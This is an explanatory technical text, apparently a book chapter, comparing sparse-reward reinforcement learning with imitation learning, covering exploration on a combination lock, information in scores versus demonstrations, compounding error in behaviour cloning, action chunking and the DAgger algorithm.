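A reward can match the task metric exactly and still give an untrained arm almost nothing to learn from. Under the 10-point insertion score, the arm first has to find a sequence of movements that works by chance, which is the problem of exploration. When an attempt succeeds, the arm gets a single number for about 25 movements, and the problem of credit assignment is to determine which of them mattered.

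A demonstration largely removes both problems. It gives the policy a successful example to learn from, as long as the teacher succeeded, and the teacher's recorded actions give every step its own target. If the teacher pushed down at step 12 and the policy would have turned the wrist, training can correct the error at that step without knowing how the episode ended.

### A lock with ten steps

A combination lock is the classic toy problem for exploration. Suppose the lock has a fixed combination of ten steps, and at each step the learner has to pick the one right action out of four. A wrong action ends the episode with a score of 0, while ten right actions open the lock and score 1.

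There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences and only one works, so a learner that guesses at random succeeds once in that many episodes on average. A single demonstration shows all ten correct actions. Identifying one of four equally likely actions takes 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers, so the demonstration gives all 20 bits needed to identify the working sequence.

Suppose the designer also gives a reward of 1 for every right action. The learner can then tell from a failed episode that its last action was wrong and the earlier ones were right. Next time, it repeats the right ones and tries a new action at the step where it failed. With three wrong actions at each of ten steps, it fails at most 30 times before the lock opens, and about 15 times on average.

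A reward at every step thus shortens the search from about a million episodes to at most 31, and a demonstration shortens it to one. Most of the reduction comes from having a signal at every step, and much less comes from seeing the right action instead of a score for a guess. But the designer had to recognise the right action at each step before she could reward it, and formulas that reward intermediate progress often go wrong, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. An operator who can open the lock also provides a signal at every step just by opening it, without anyone having to write a formula.

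Step rewards that only seem plausible may not help. *SeekJudge* (2026) tested scoring each step separately when training agents to operate computer programs. For one model, success on test tasks rose by 1.5 points in one category and fell by 1.7 and 10 points in two others. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), training with the step penalties built into a box-pushing puzzle worked only slightly better than plain reinforcement learning, while step rewards learned from whole attempts worked better than the penalties.

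Whitehead (1991) proved results much like those for the lock, but for tasks in which a mistake moves the learner away from the goal instead of ending the episode. The learner acts at random until it first reaches the goal. In some tasks, such as building an engine by fitting parts together, a random move is more likely to increase the distance to the goal than to reduce it. Search time then grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. Even if only 55% of the moves that change the distance go the wrong way, adding ten steps to that greatest distance multiplies the search time by about seven.

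In Whitehead's analysis, a learner's search time grows only in proportion to the length of the solution if a critic marks each action right or wrong, or if the learner can watch a skilled model. Both results require that the learner can return to earlier situations, for instance by starting over. Otherwise, the critic's feedback comes after the learner has left the state it applies to, and a learner that strays from the model's path gets no help there.

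### Searching at random and searching well

The million-episode figure assumes random guessing, but a learner can do better without any extra reward. If it records when each episode ended, it can identify which action was wrong and open the lock after at most 30 failures.

The simplest exploration methods don't do this. Under $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, the learner usually takes the action it currently rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this is only inefficient for one-step decisions, but on a combination lock its losses grow exponentially with the number of steps, because a method that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess all the right actions at once. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why on a lock with two actions per step. The learner's estimates all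 start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, so it rates both actions equally and chooses between them at random.

Policy-gradient methods also get stuck when no attempt earns a reward. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a chain of states in which one of four actions leads forward and the other three lead back. An attempt that never reaches the end earns nothing, so the gradient estimated from such attempts is zero and the policy doesn't change.

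Careful exploration helps less when a wrong action leads into a dead end that looks just like the right path and the episode carries on to step ten. Each failure then rules out only one sequence, so even a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a learner loses by seeing only the total reward at the end, if it explores as well as it can. The answer depends on a property of the task called coverability:

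$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1, \dots, \mu_H}\; \max_{h,\, \pi}\; \max_{s,\, a}\; \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h$ is a single distribution over states and actions at that step, meant to cover every policy. The formula measures how badly the best choice of $\mu_h$ under-represents the policy it covers worst. A low value means that the policies don't lead to too many different places. On the lock, the value is at most 8 if the learner can see whether it is still on the right path, because each step then has two possible states, on the path or off it, with four actions in each.

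Chen and colleagues show that when coverability is low, the final score is almost as good as a reward at every step. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best return. This is about $H$ times the bound for a comparable method with step rewards, so about ten times for a ten-step task. The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that among the explanations that roughly fit the scores so far, it favours those in which a high return is still possible. It therefore keeps testing actions it hasn't ruled out. The calculation this requires is inefficient, but the bound doesn't reflect that because it counts only episodes.

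But the same paper constructs a class of two-step tasks where learning from only the final score takes exponentially more episodes. A list of $d$ numbers determines the rewards, and the learner is given the rules for how its actions change the state. If it receives the reward for each step separately, it needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If it receives only the sum of the rewards, the number of episodes grows exponentially with $d$, whatever algorithm it uses. Sparse rewards can therefore make a task hard even for a learner that explores well, though on many tasks, including the lock, poor exploration causes most of the difficulty.

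### At most one bit

A pass/fail score can carry at most 1 bit, and it carries less whenever the result is predictable. If the learner succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the score is the binary entropy of $p$:

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If only one sequence of actions works, the corresponding quantity for a demonstration is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the learner would have produced that sequence. It measures how surprising the right sequence is to the learner.

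| Learner's success rate | Bits in a demonstration | Bits in a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the untrained lock) | 20 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Random search takes about a million episodes on the lock, and their scores add up to about 21 bits, close to the 20 bits that one demonstration provides. The gap per episode closes as the learner improves. At a success rate of 50%, a score and a demonstration provide the same amount of information, and above that the score provides more, because the learner already expects most of what the teacher does.

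*On-Policy Distillation*, a Thinking Machines post on training language models, notes that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per episode, regardless of how many tokens the model wrote. A low score for a wrong answer to a maths problem makes the whole attempt less likely, but the model doesn't learn whether it mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake.

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models on such scores, has the model make several attempts at the same question. In its simplest version, every token in an attempt gets a credit equal to that attempt's score minus the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, every token in it gets +0.875 and every token in the other seven gets −0.125. When an attempt goes wrong only in its last line, the correct tokens before it get the same negative credit as the mistake. Hübotter, Lübeck and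 colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that if all the attempts in a group get the same score, the credit is zero everywhere and learning stalls. With a success rate of 1%, that happens in about 92% of groups of eight.

Many tasks produce more feedback than the score that training uses. When a program crashes, the error message often gives the line and the type of error. Hübotter and colleagues show the model this message together with its failed attempt, and recompute how likely the model would have been to write each token had it known about the error. Training lowers the probability of tokens that now look unlikely and raises the probability of better alternatives. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy this way, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy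 with a quarter of the attempts. The model was still learning from its own attempts, so in this experiment training on the score alone was a large part of what had limited its performance.

Designers can also keep the success rate away from the extremes by using a curriculum, which starts with easy versions of a task and makes them harder as the learner improves. On the lock, the learner could first practise a one-step combination, then two steps, then three. Once it has mastered the earlier steps, it has a one-in-four chance of guessing the new one, so each score carries about 0.8 bits. But someone has to provide the shorter locks, which takes much the same knowledge as rewarding each step.

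*TorsionNet* (2020), which uses reinforcement learning to search for the shapes a molecule can take, analyses this kind of curriculum on a lock with two actions per step. With random exploration, working up through every length to $T$ steps takes on the order of $AT^3$ samples, where $A$ is the number of actions, while attempting the longest lock directly takes on the order of $2^T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a 30-step lock takes 54,000 samples with the curriculum and more than a billion without it. For ten steps the formulas give 2,000 and 1,024, so they show no advantage for the curriculum at that length.

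In games, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. A player that trains against a copy of itself wins about half of its decisive games, whether it is a beginner or a champion, because its opponent improves along with it. Wins and losses therefore stay about equally likely, which is when a score carries the most information.

### A proved gap, and what it assumes

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, proved that imitation can be exponentially faster than any reinforcement learning algorithm on some tasks. They measured speed by regret, the total extra cost the learner runs up over $N$ episodes compared with the teacher:

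$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\mu(\pi_n) - \mu(\pi^*)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected cost of an episode, $\pi_n$ the learner's policy in episode $n$, and $\pi^*$ the teacher's policy. A learner that catches up sooner has less regret.

The example is a tree in which the learner turns left or right at every fork and receives a random cost at the end. With ten forks on each path, there are 1,024 endings, each with its own unknown average cost. A learner using trial and error can only learn about an ending by reaching it, so the problem is like choosing among 1,024 slot machines. If the tree has $S$ states, any reinforcement learning algorithm has regret at least on the order of $\sqrt{SN}$ for some choice of costs.

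The imitator also walks down the tree, but for every fork it passes, the teacher gives it the expected costs of turning left and right, assuming perfect play afterwards. After one episode it has learned the first turn and never has to visit the other half of the tree. After two it has learned the second turn, and after at most ten, the whole path. Its regret is at most of order $\ln S$. With ten forks, $\sqrt{S}$ is about 45 and $\ln S$ about 8; with 30 forks, they are about 46,000 and 21.

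This teacher provides much more than a recording does. The proof assumes that the teacher is optimal and can give the exact value of both turns, including the one it would never take, at any fork the learner reaches. Sun and colleagues also prove a version for noisy values, provided the errors average to zero. The regret then grows with $\sqrt{N}$, as in reinforcement learning, but depends on $S$ only through its logarithm. A program that can restart a simulator from any state can produce such estimates by trying an action and letting the teacher finish the episode. A person guiding a robot arm would find that much harder. In this tree, an optimal teacher could also just demonstrate the best path in one episode.

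For general tasks with a finite number of states and actions, the paper finds a smaller gap of about $\sqrt{HAS}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The evidence for this gap is weaker because it compares the regret guaranteed for the paper's imitation method with the regret earlier work guaranteed for a reinforcement learning method. Better reinforcement learning algorithms or better proofs about them could narrow the gap.

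The paper's simulated robot experiments support the same conclusion. In one task, the learner has to swing up a jointed pendulum within 200 steps. A randomly initialised policy almost never earned any reward, and reinforcement learning failed to improve at all in six of ten trials. The imitation method ended up 5.8% better than its teacher. But the researchers had trained the teachers for these experiments with reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't include the episodes used for that training.

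### Bits about what?

Bits measure how much a learner could find out from an episode, but not whether it is useful. Suppose two of the four actions work at every step of the lock. A learner now needs only 1 bit per step, or 10 bits in total, to find a combination that opens it. If the teacher picks freely between the two good actions, a demonstration still contains 20 bits, but 10 of them only record which good action the teacher picked at each step. Behaviour cloning trains on all 20 equally, so it penalises the policy for choosing the other good action.

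For language models, those extra bits include tone, phrasing and layout. Thinking Machines mentions earlier evidence that a student model can learn a teacher's style and confidence without necessarily learning its factual accuracy. This is probably because style affects almost every token, while a factual error may affect only one or two, so a student can match the teacher closely on average and still get the facts wrong.

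The lock example also assumes a worse starting point than most learners have. A pretrained language model doesn't pick tokens at random, and neither does a robot policy that has already learned from demonstrations pick its actions at random. If a policy gets each step of the lock right 90% of the time, it opens the lock in about 35% of episodes. A demonstration then carries about 1.5 bits and a score about 0.9 bits, compared with 20 bits and 0.00002 bits for the beginner. A designer may well prefer the score in this case, particularly if a computer can run and score thousands of attempts in the time it takes a person to record one demonstration.

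Sun and colleagues trained networks to parse handwritten algebra and found that the starting point mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning scored 0.26 out of 1 from a random start and 0.83 from a cloned policy. Almost all of that difference came from the cloning, which scored 0.81 by itself. Even pretrained models almost never succeed on some tasks. Some of the programming questions in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments were so hard that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving them at least once in 64 attempts, which is about one success in 2,000 attempts at best.

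A score can also carry information that no demonstration contains, because it measures success directly, at least when the designer has defined success correctly. Suppose the lock has a second combination that scores 2 points. If the teacher knows only the first, even a thousand demonstrations will contain no hint of the second, and a learner that copies the teacher perfectly will always score 1. A learner trained on the score may take a very long time to find the second combination, but if it does, the higher score will favor switching to it.

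The teacher's values in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* have some of the advantages of both demonstrations and scores. The learner gets them at every step, as it does a demonstration's actions, but they estimate the task's own cost. The learner can therefore choose the action with the lowest expected cost even when the teacher would have chosen a different one. On a simulated pole-balancing task where the teacher was not optimal, the learner outperformed it by 25%.

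## Cloning demonstrations, and how small errors grow

A recorded demonstration gives a policy a target action at every step, but only for situations the teacher encountered. Once a policy trained by behaviour cloning takes control, its own actions determine what it observes next. The success of cloning therefore depends largely on how one small error affects the rest of the episode.

### From recordings to a running policy

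The designer first chooses a teacher, which can be a person, a hand-written controller or a trained network. A clone copies the teacher's habits along with its skill, so the teacher should succeed reliably and do the task consistently. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error will average the two and steer straight at the obstacle.

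She then records an observation and an action at every step. The observations have to be the same kind the policy will get when it runs. An operator who looks directly at the socket may react to a scratch or a shadow that the robot's wrist camera doesn't show, and the policy then has to predict actions whose causes are missing from its input.

She should also record demonstrations with different starting positions, objects and lighting, over the range the robot will meet. If all fifty demonstrations start with the peg in the same position, the robot will mostly learn a single path.

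To fit the policy, she minimises the log loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$$

Here $\pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the teacher took at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, 50% gives 0.7, and 1% gives 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. The log loss changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so a computer can reduce it in small steps, whereas a count of mismatches jumps whenever the policy's most probable action changes. Language models are trained with the same formula to predict the next token of human-written text. For continuous actions, the policy can output a bell curve over possible actions, and if the curve's width is fixed, minimising the log loss is the same as minimising the squared error.

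Finally, she tests the policy. She can check how well it predicts the teacher's actions in demonstrations held back from training. These should be whole episodes, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical. This check catches a policy that has memorised its training data, but it only uses observations from episodes the teacher controlled. To find out whether the policy can do the task, she has to run it, preferably many times, and measure the task metric. After 18 successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

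A learner can predict a demonstrator's actions well and still perform the task badly. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a driving game in which a linear formula learned to predict a person's steering from the screen image. The formula was rich enough to predict the steering well, and it had not overfitted, since its error on held-back data was close to its error on the training data. The car still left the track three or four times per lap, and more training data didn't stop this.

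### A driver that only saw good driving

Dean Pomerleau had identified the cause of this problem in the late 1980s, while building a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the right steering direction. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, including those of a badly placed van. The network chose from 45 steering directions, and on new generated pictures its choice was within two steps of the right one about 90% of the time. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

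Pomerleau wanted to train on real driving instead, but warned in the same paper that the network would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. A good driver provides almost no examples of recovery because she stays in the middle.

His solution appears in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, published two years later. A person drove the van while the computer recorded camera images and steering directions. To give the network examples of recoveries that the driver hadn't demonstrated, the software generated 14 more images from each original by shifting and rotating it, as if the van had been up to 1.25 metres to one side or had pointed up to 6 degrees the wrong way. It then used a simple geometric model to label each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van back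 to the point the driver had been heading for.

Training on long straight stretches could also make the network lose its ability to take bends. To prevent this, the software kept a pool of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time, discarding old examples whose steering directions resembled those of the new ones, so that the pool always contained a variety of turns. Training took about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, whereas the earlier method had required six hours of computing just to generate the pictures. After training, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never seen.

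Pomerleau reported no test run without the extra images, so his experiments don't show how badly the van would have driven otherwise. The method also relied on the fact that software can easily calculate how a flat road looks from a metre to the left, and how to steer back. For a peg jammed against the rim of a socket, software would have to predict the contact forces as well as the image, and no equally simple formula gives the right recovery.

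### From one error in a hundred to a lost episode

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the performance lost to missing recoveries, and it grows with the square of the horizon. The reasoning takes only a few lines.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the teacher's, averaged over the steps of the teacher's own episodes, and suppose that each step can cost at most 1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the situations the teacher would have been in, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $h$ is at most the error rate at that step, $\varepsilon_h$. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on and loses all $H - h + 1$ remaining steps. Its expected extra cost compared with the teacher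 is therefore at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h\,(H - h + 1) \;\le\; H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h \;=\; \varepsilon H^2$$

If mistakes did not affect later steps, as in classifying unrelated photographs, the learner would lose only $\varepsilon H$ steps per episode. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, that is one step, while the quadratic bound is 100 steps, the entire episode.

The bound is loose here because it adds up the probabilities of error at every step, even though a policy can make its first mistake only once. For a policy that errs independently with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, the exact expected loss is about 37 steps in a 100-step task and about half a step in a ten-step task. The loss grows about 70-fold when the episode is ten times as long, although the policy's accuracy on held-back demonstrations is 99% in both cases.

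Mistakes are easier to recover from in most tasks. Bagnell suggests reading the horizon in the bound as how long one mistake can affect the outcome, instead of the total number of decisions. A car that drives into a ditch loses the rest of the episode, but one that drifts off-centre and is back in lane five steps later loses five steps per mistake, or about $5\varepsilon H$ in all. In the example above, that is five steps out of 100.

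### Why longer episodes may cost nothing extra

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for methods that keep the teacher involved during training. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that it is too pessimistic about ordinary cloning under some fairly common conditions. Their result is easiest to follow when the teacher is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the teacher's.

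Consider one bad policy in the set, and let $\rho$ be the probability that it disagrees with the teacher at least once during an episode. It agrees with all the actions in one demonstration with probability $1-\rho$, and with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. Adding this up over all the policies in the set shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that still fits all the demonstrations satisfies

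$$\rho \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the chosen policy departs from the teacher in at most 1.8% of episodes, whether an episode has ten steps or 10,000. If the reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, the policy therefore scores at most 0.018 less than the teacher on average. If the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, a departure can lower the score by up to $H$, so over 100 steps the average shortfall is at most 1.8 points out of 100.

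Log loss extends this reasoning to policies that assign probabilities to actions. The log probabilities of the teacher's actions in an episode add up to the log probability that the policy would reproduce the whole sequence, so training already compares whole episodes. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of the network's complexity replaces $\ln|\Pi|$.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is correct, but the older analysis became pessimistic when it combined the bound with a separate estimate of $\varepsilon$. In the example, that estimate would also be about 0.018, which would make $\varepsilon H^2$ 184 steps in a 100-step task. But if the policy departs from the teacher in only 1.8% of episodes, it loses at most 1.8 steps per episode on average. Its mistakes are either spread out, with an error rate per step far below 0.018, or bunched together in a few bad episodes.

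The result also depends on using one policy for all the steps. A designer could instead train a separate policy for each step, but each would then learn only from the $n$ examples recorded at its own step. If $\Pi_1$ is the set of choices for a single step, the logarithm of the number of combined policies is $H\ln|\Pi_1|$, which brings back a factor of $H$. Leaving out constants and $\delta$, Foster and colleagues' rates for a predictable teacher are:

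| Reward | One policy for every step | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per episode | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / n$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / n$ |

Experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, also varied the episode length. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone did not fall further behind its teacher as the episodes got longer. However, the teachers were trained neural networks, which are easier for another network to copy closely than a person is.

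The most demanding assumption is that one of the available policies matches the teacher. If none does, $\varepsilon$ stops falling at some level above zero however many demonstrations the designer collects, and the old worst case applies again. Bagnell had already called this kind of assumption far too strict in general. His driving game may be an example, since a linear formula can predict a person's steering closely without reproducing it exactly. When the teacher is unpredictable, Foster and colleagues' bound on the shortfall shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

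### An error too small to see

Neither argument applies easily to a robot arm. In both, a step is either right or wrong, but the arm's joint velocities almost never match the teacher's exactly. Success depends on whether the slight differences stay small.

Suppose a gripper is offset from the teacher's path. On its own, the arm's controller shrinks this offset to 0.9 of its size at each step. The teacher would also steer back by 0.4 of the offset, shrinking it to 0.5 of its size. But her demonstrations never leave the path, so they show only zero correction at zero offset. A policy that steers the wrong way, by 0.3 of the offset, fits them perfectly. Under that policy, the offset grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so an initial offset of a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 90 centimetres after 50 steps.

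The arm in this example would have settled down by itself, and the teacher would have made it settle faster. The learned policy caused the instability by reacting to its own errors in a way that the training data could not correct. The general definition of exponential compounding is that

$$\text{error when the policy runs} \;\gtrsim\; C^H \times \text{error on the demonstrations}$$

for some $C$ greater than 1, where the left side adds up how far the learner's states and actions are from the teacher's.

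Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that no training formula can prevent errors from compounding exponentially on every task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result in two parts. The first covers stable systems, which settle down by themselves. On some tasks with smooth dynamics and a smooth, stable teacher, every algorithm suffers exponential compounding if it produces the usual kind of policy, which is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. The second part covers systems that are unstable without active control, like a pole balanced on a hand. On some of these tasks, every algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations fails in the same way, whatever kind of policy it produces.

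These are worst cases constructed for the proof, but a designer can still learn from them what to change. She can change the kind of policy if the system is stable, but she needs different data if it is unstable.

Zhang and colleagues analyse one remedy for each. For stable systems, the remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a block of several actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before the next observation. In the gripper example, if the wrong reaction affects only the first move of a ten-step block, the offset grows by a factor of 1.2 once and then shrinks for nine steps, ending at less than half its original size. If the wrong reaction distorted all ten moves equally, the offset would still grow, but by a factor of about 2.3 per block instead of 6.2 over ten steps without chunking. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long blocks prevent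 exponential compounding when the system is stable by itself.

Many robot arms satisfy this condition because the policy only issues target positions and a conventional controller moves the arm to them. A small error in a target then causes a small error in position, which disappears once the targets are right again. But acting without observing the pole would be the worst thing to do in the balancing task, because the pole falls further from upright at every step.

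The other remedy is to add random noise to the teacher's actions while she demonstrates. The noise pushes the system slightly off her path, so the recording includes how she gets back. In the example, a single push of one millimetre would show that the right correction is −0.4 of the offset, and the policy with +0.3 would no longer fit the data. In the analysis, random pushes of a fixed size are enough, and the teacher doesn't need to see how the learner behaves. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that consult the teacher repeatedly.

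So flawless demonstrations can be worse training data than slightly disturbed ones, which also show how to recover from errors. Pomerleau's shifted images supplied this information by calculation. Adding noise works even when nobody can calculate the recovery, but the teacher must be able to recover safely, so a designer would probably not want to jolt an operator's arm while it holds a full glass.

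### Why blocks of actions help

Nearly every large robot policy of the past few years predicts actions in blocks, but researchers have disagreed about why this helps. People pause and move in smooth sequences, which a block may capture better than separate decisions do. A policy that decides once every ten steps also has fewer chances to go wrong. Some researchers have suggested that predicting further ahead teaches the network to use its images better.

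Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* Much of their evidence comes from Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, each with 50 successful human demonstrations. They trained policies to predict the next 20 actions from camera images. They could then run a policy in the usual way, executing a block of actions at a time, or as a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier.

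Delayed policies did slightly better than blocks, with an average success rate of 94.0% compared with 89.2%. A policy that used the current observation to choose one action at a time averaged 68.9%. Delayed policies should have done worse than blocks if blocks helped because they keep a sequence of actions together or reduce the number of decisions. A version of π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, further trained on Libero, also performed as well with delayed observations as with blocks.

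An observation ten steps old also gave the lowest error when predicting the demonstrators' actions on held-back data. If people chose each action purely from what they saw at that moment, the current image should have been the most informative.

One reason is that people pause. In the drawer task, the demonstrators stopped for several steps when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The image doesn't change during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't tell when to start pulling. If the demonstrators always waited ten steps, the training data would contain ten examples of waiting for each example of pulling, and the policy would wait with a probability of about 91% at every step. It would pull immediately about one time in 11, and would still be waiting after 20 steps about one time in seven. An observation from before the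 pause shows the arm still moving toward the handle, which gives the policy a way to time the pull.

Pauses and similar habits don't fully explain why blocks help. Across the 90 tasks, the researchers found little relation between how much an older observation improved prediction and how much blocks improved success. On several tasks, the current image predicted the demonstrators' actions about as well alone as with an older observation, yet the policy that used only the current image still failed far more often. This fits compounding error, which builds after the policy's first mistake, even if its predictions were good on the demonstrators' path.

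Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations also help, because the learner made them before accumulating as much error, so they resemble the demonstrations more closely. For smooth, predictable dynamics, they construct a case in which a policy that reacts to the current state does worse than the teacher by an amount of order $2^H\varepsilon$. With blocks or delays of $k$ steps, the shortfall is at most of order $(k+1)^{H/k}\varepsilon$ if the policy predicts well over the whole block. When actions are target positions that the arm reaches almost at once, the corresponding rates are only $H^2\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon/k$. The guarantee is the same for delays and blocks, so it doesn't depend on making fewer decisions. In the gripper example, the offset would grow by about 6% per step instead of 20% if the policy reacted wrongly to the offset from ten steps earlier.

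But delays did worse than blocks on Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks with human demonstrations. The difference was clearest on Tool Hang, in which the robot assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. The success rates below are for the best block length and the best delay on each set of tasks.

| Tasks | One action, current observation | Blocks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
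| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining gap by comparing a block policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are usually better than those of a typical member. During training, the network learns to predict the same action from the current observation and from each earlier observation in the block. The errors in these predictions differ somewhat. Executing blocks uses all of the predictions in turn, rather than only one of them as a fixed delay does.

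To test this, the researchers kept the network trained on blocks but picked a delay at random at every step. This method uses all the predictions without executing a planned sequence. It recovered most of the difference, reaching 71.8% on Tool Hang. It was still about three points behind blocks on both Tool Hang and Square.

Another of their results fits this explanation less well. If the network contains an ensemble, averaging its predictions should work well, and across the Robomimic tasks this did lower prediction error on held-out data nearly to that of a real ensemble of separately trained networks. But on Tool Hang the averaged actions succeeded only 42.2% of the time, less often than actions from a single fixed delay. So some of the benefit of blocks must come from something prediction error doesn't measure. The researchers also report that policies built as explicit ensembles beat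 ordinary blocks in many settings, which supports their explanation more directly.

Predicting blocks of actions is currently a sensible default for a robot arm trained on human demonstrations. Running the same network with delayed observations is an easy alternative to test because it needs no retraining.

### Recognising compounding error

When a cloned policy fails, the designer can start by comparing its prediction error on the training demonstrations with its error on held-back ones. If both are high, the policy may be too simple, the observations may lack something the teacher used, or the teacher may be inconsistent. If only the held-back error is high, the policy has overfitted, and more demonstrations will probably help. If both are low, the likely cause is compounding error, as in Bagnell's driving game. A policy that relies on the wrong cue can produce the same numbers, so the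 designer also needs to look at the runs.

In runs with compounding error, the policy typically starts well, drifts, and then behaves strangely in a situation unlike any demonstration. Measuring how far each observation is from the nearest one in the training data shows whether that distance grows before the failure. Another test is to start the robot in a state from the middle of a held-back demonstration. If the policy can finish the task from there but fails when it has to reach that point by itself, errors are building up along the way.

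She can test whether more demonstrations will fix the problem by training policies on a quarter, half and all of her existing demonstrations, then running each policy. Under Foster and colleagues' most favourable conditions, the shortfall halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles. A policy that fails 10% of the time with 50 demonstrations would then fail about 5% of the time with 100 and 1% with 500. If her failure rate is falling roughly this fast, collecting more demonstrations of the same kind is a reasonable plan.

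If the failure rate levels off while the prediction error is already low, more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help much, because they mostly cover the part of the task that the policy already handles. She can run the policy in blocks, or record demonstrations that begin from bad positions or include small disturbances. She can also let the learner act and ask the teacher what to do in the states it reaches, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed.

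## Having the teacher correct the learner's own attempts

A cloned policy fails in situations that its demonstrations don't cover, and the designer can rarely list those situations in advance. The easiest way to find them is to run the policy. If the teacher then says what she would have done in each state the policy reached, the next round of training includes the states that the policy's mistakes lead to.

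The standard algorithm for this kind of interactive imitation is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Record ordinary demonstrations and clone a first policy from them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
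3. Have the teacher label each of these states with the action she would have taken there.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The gripper's cloned policy steered the wrong way whenever it left the teacher's path. If the teacher corrected its attempts, the gripper would still drift on its first run, but the teacher's labels would give the right correction, and retraining on them would replace the faulty policy. The demonstrations don't need added noise, because the learner's own errors take it off the path.

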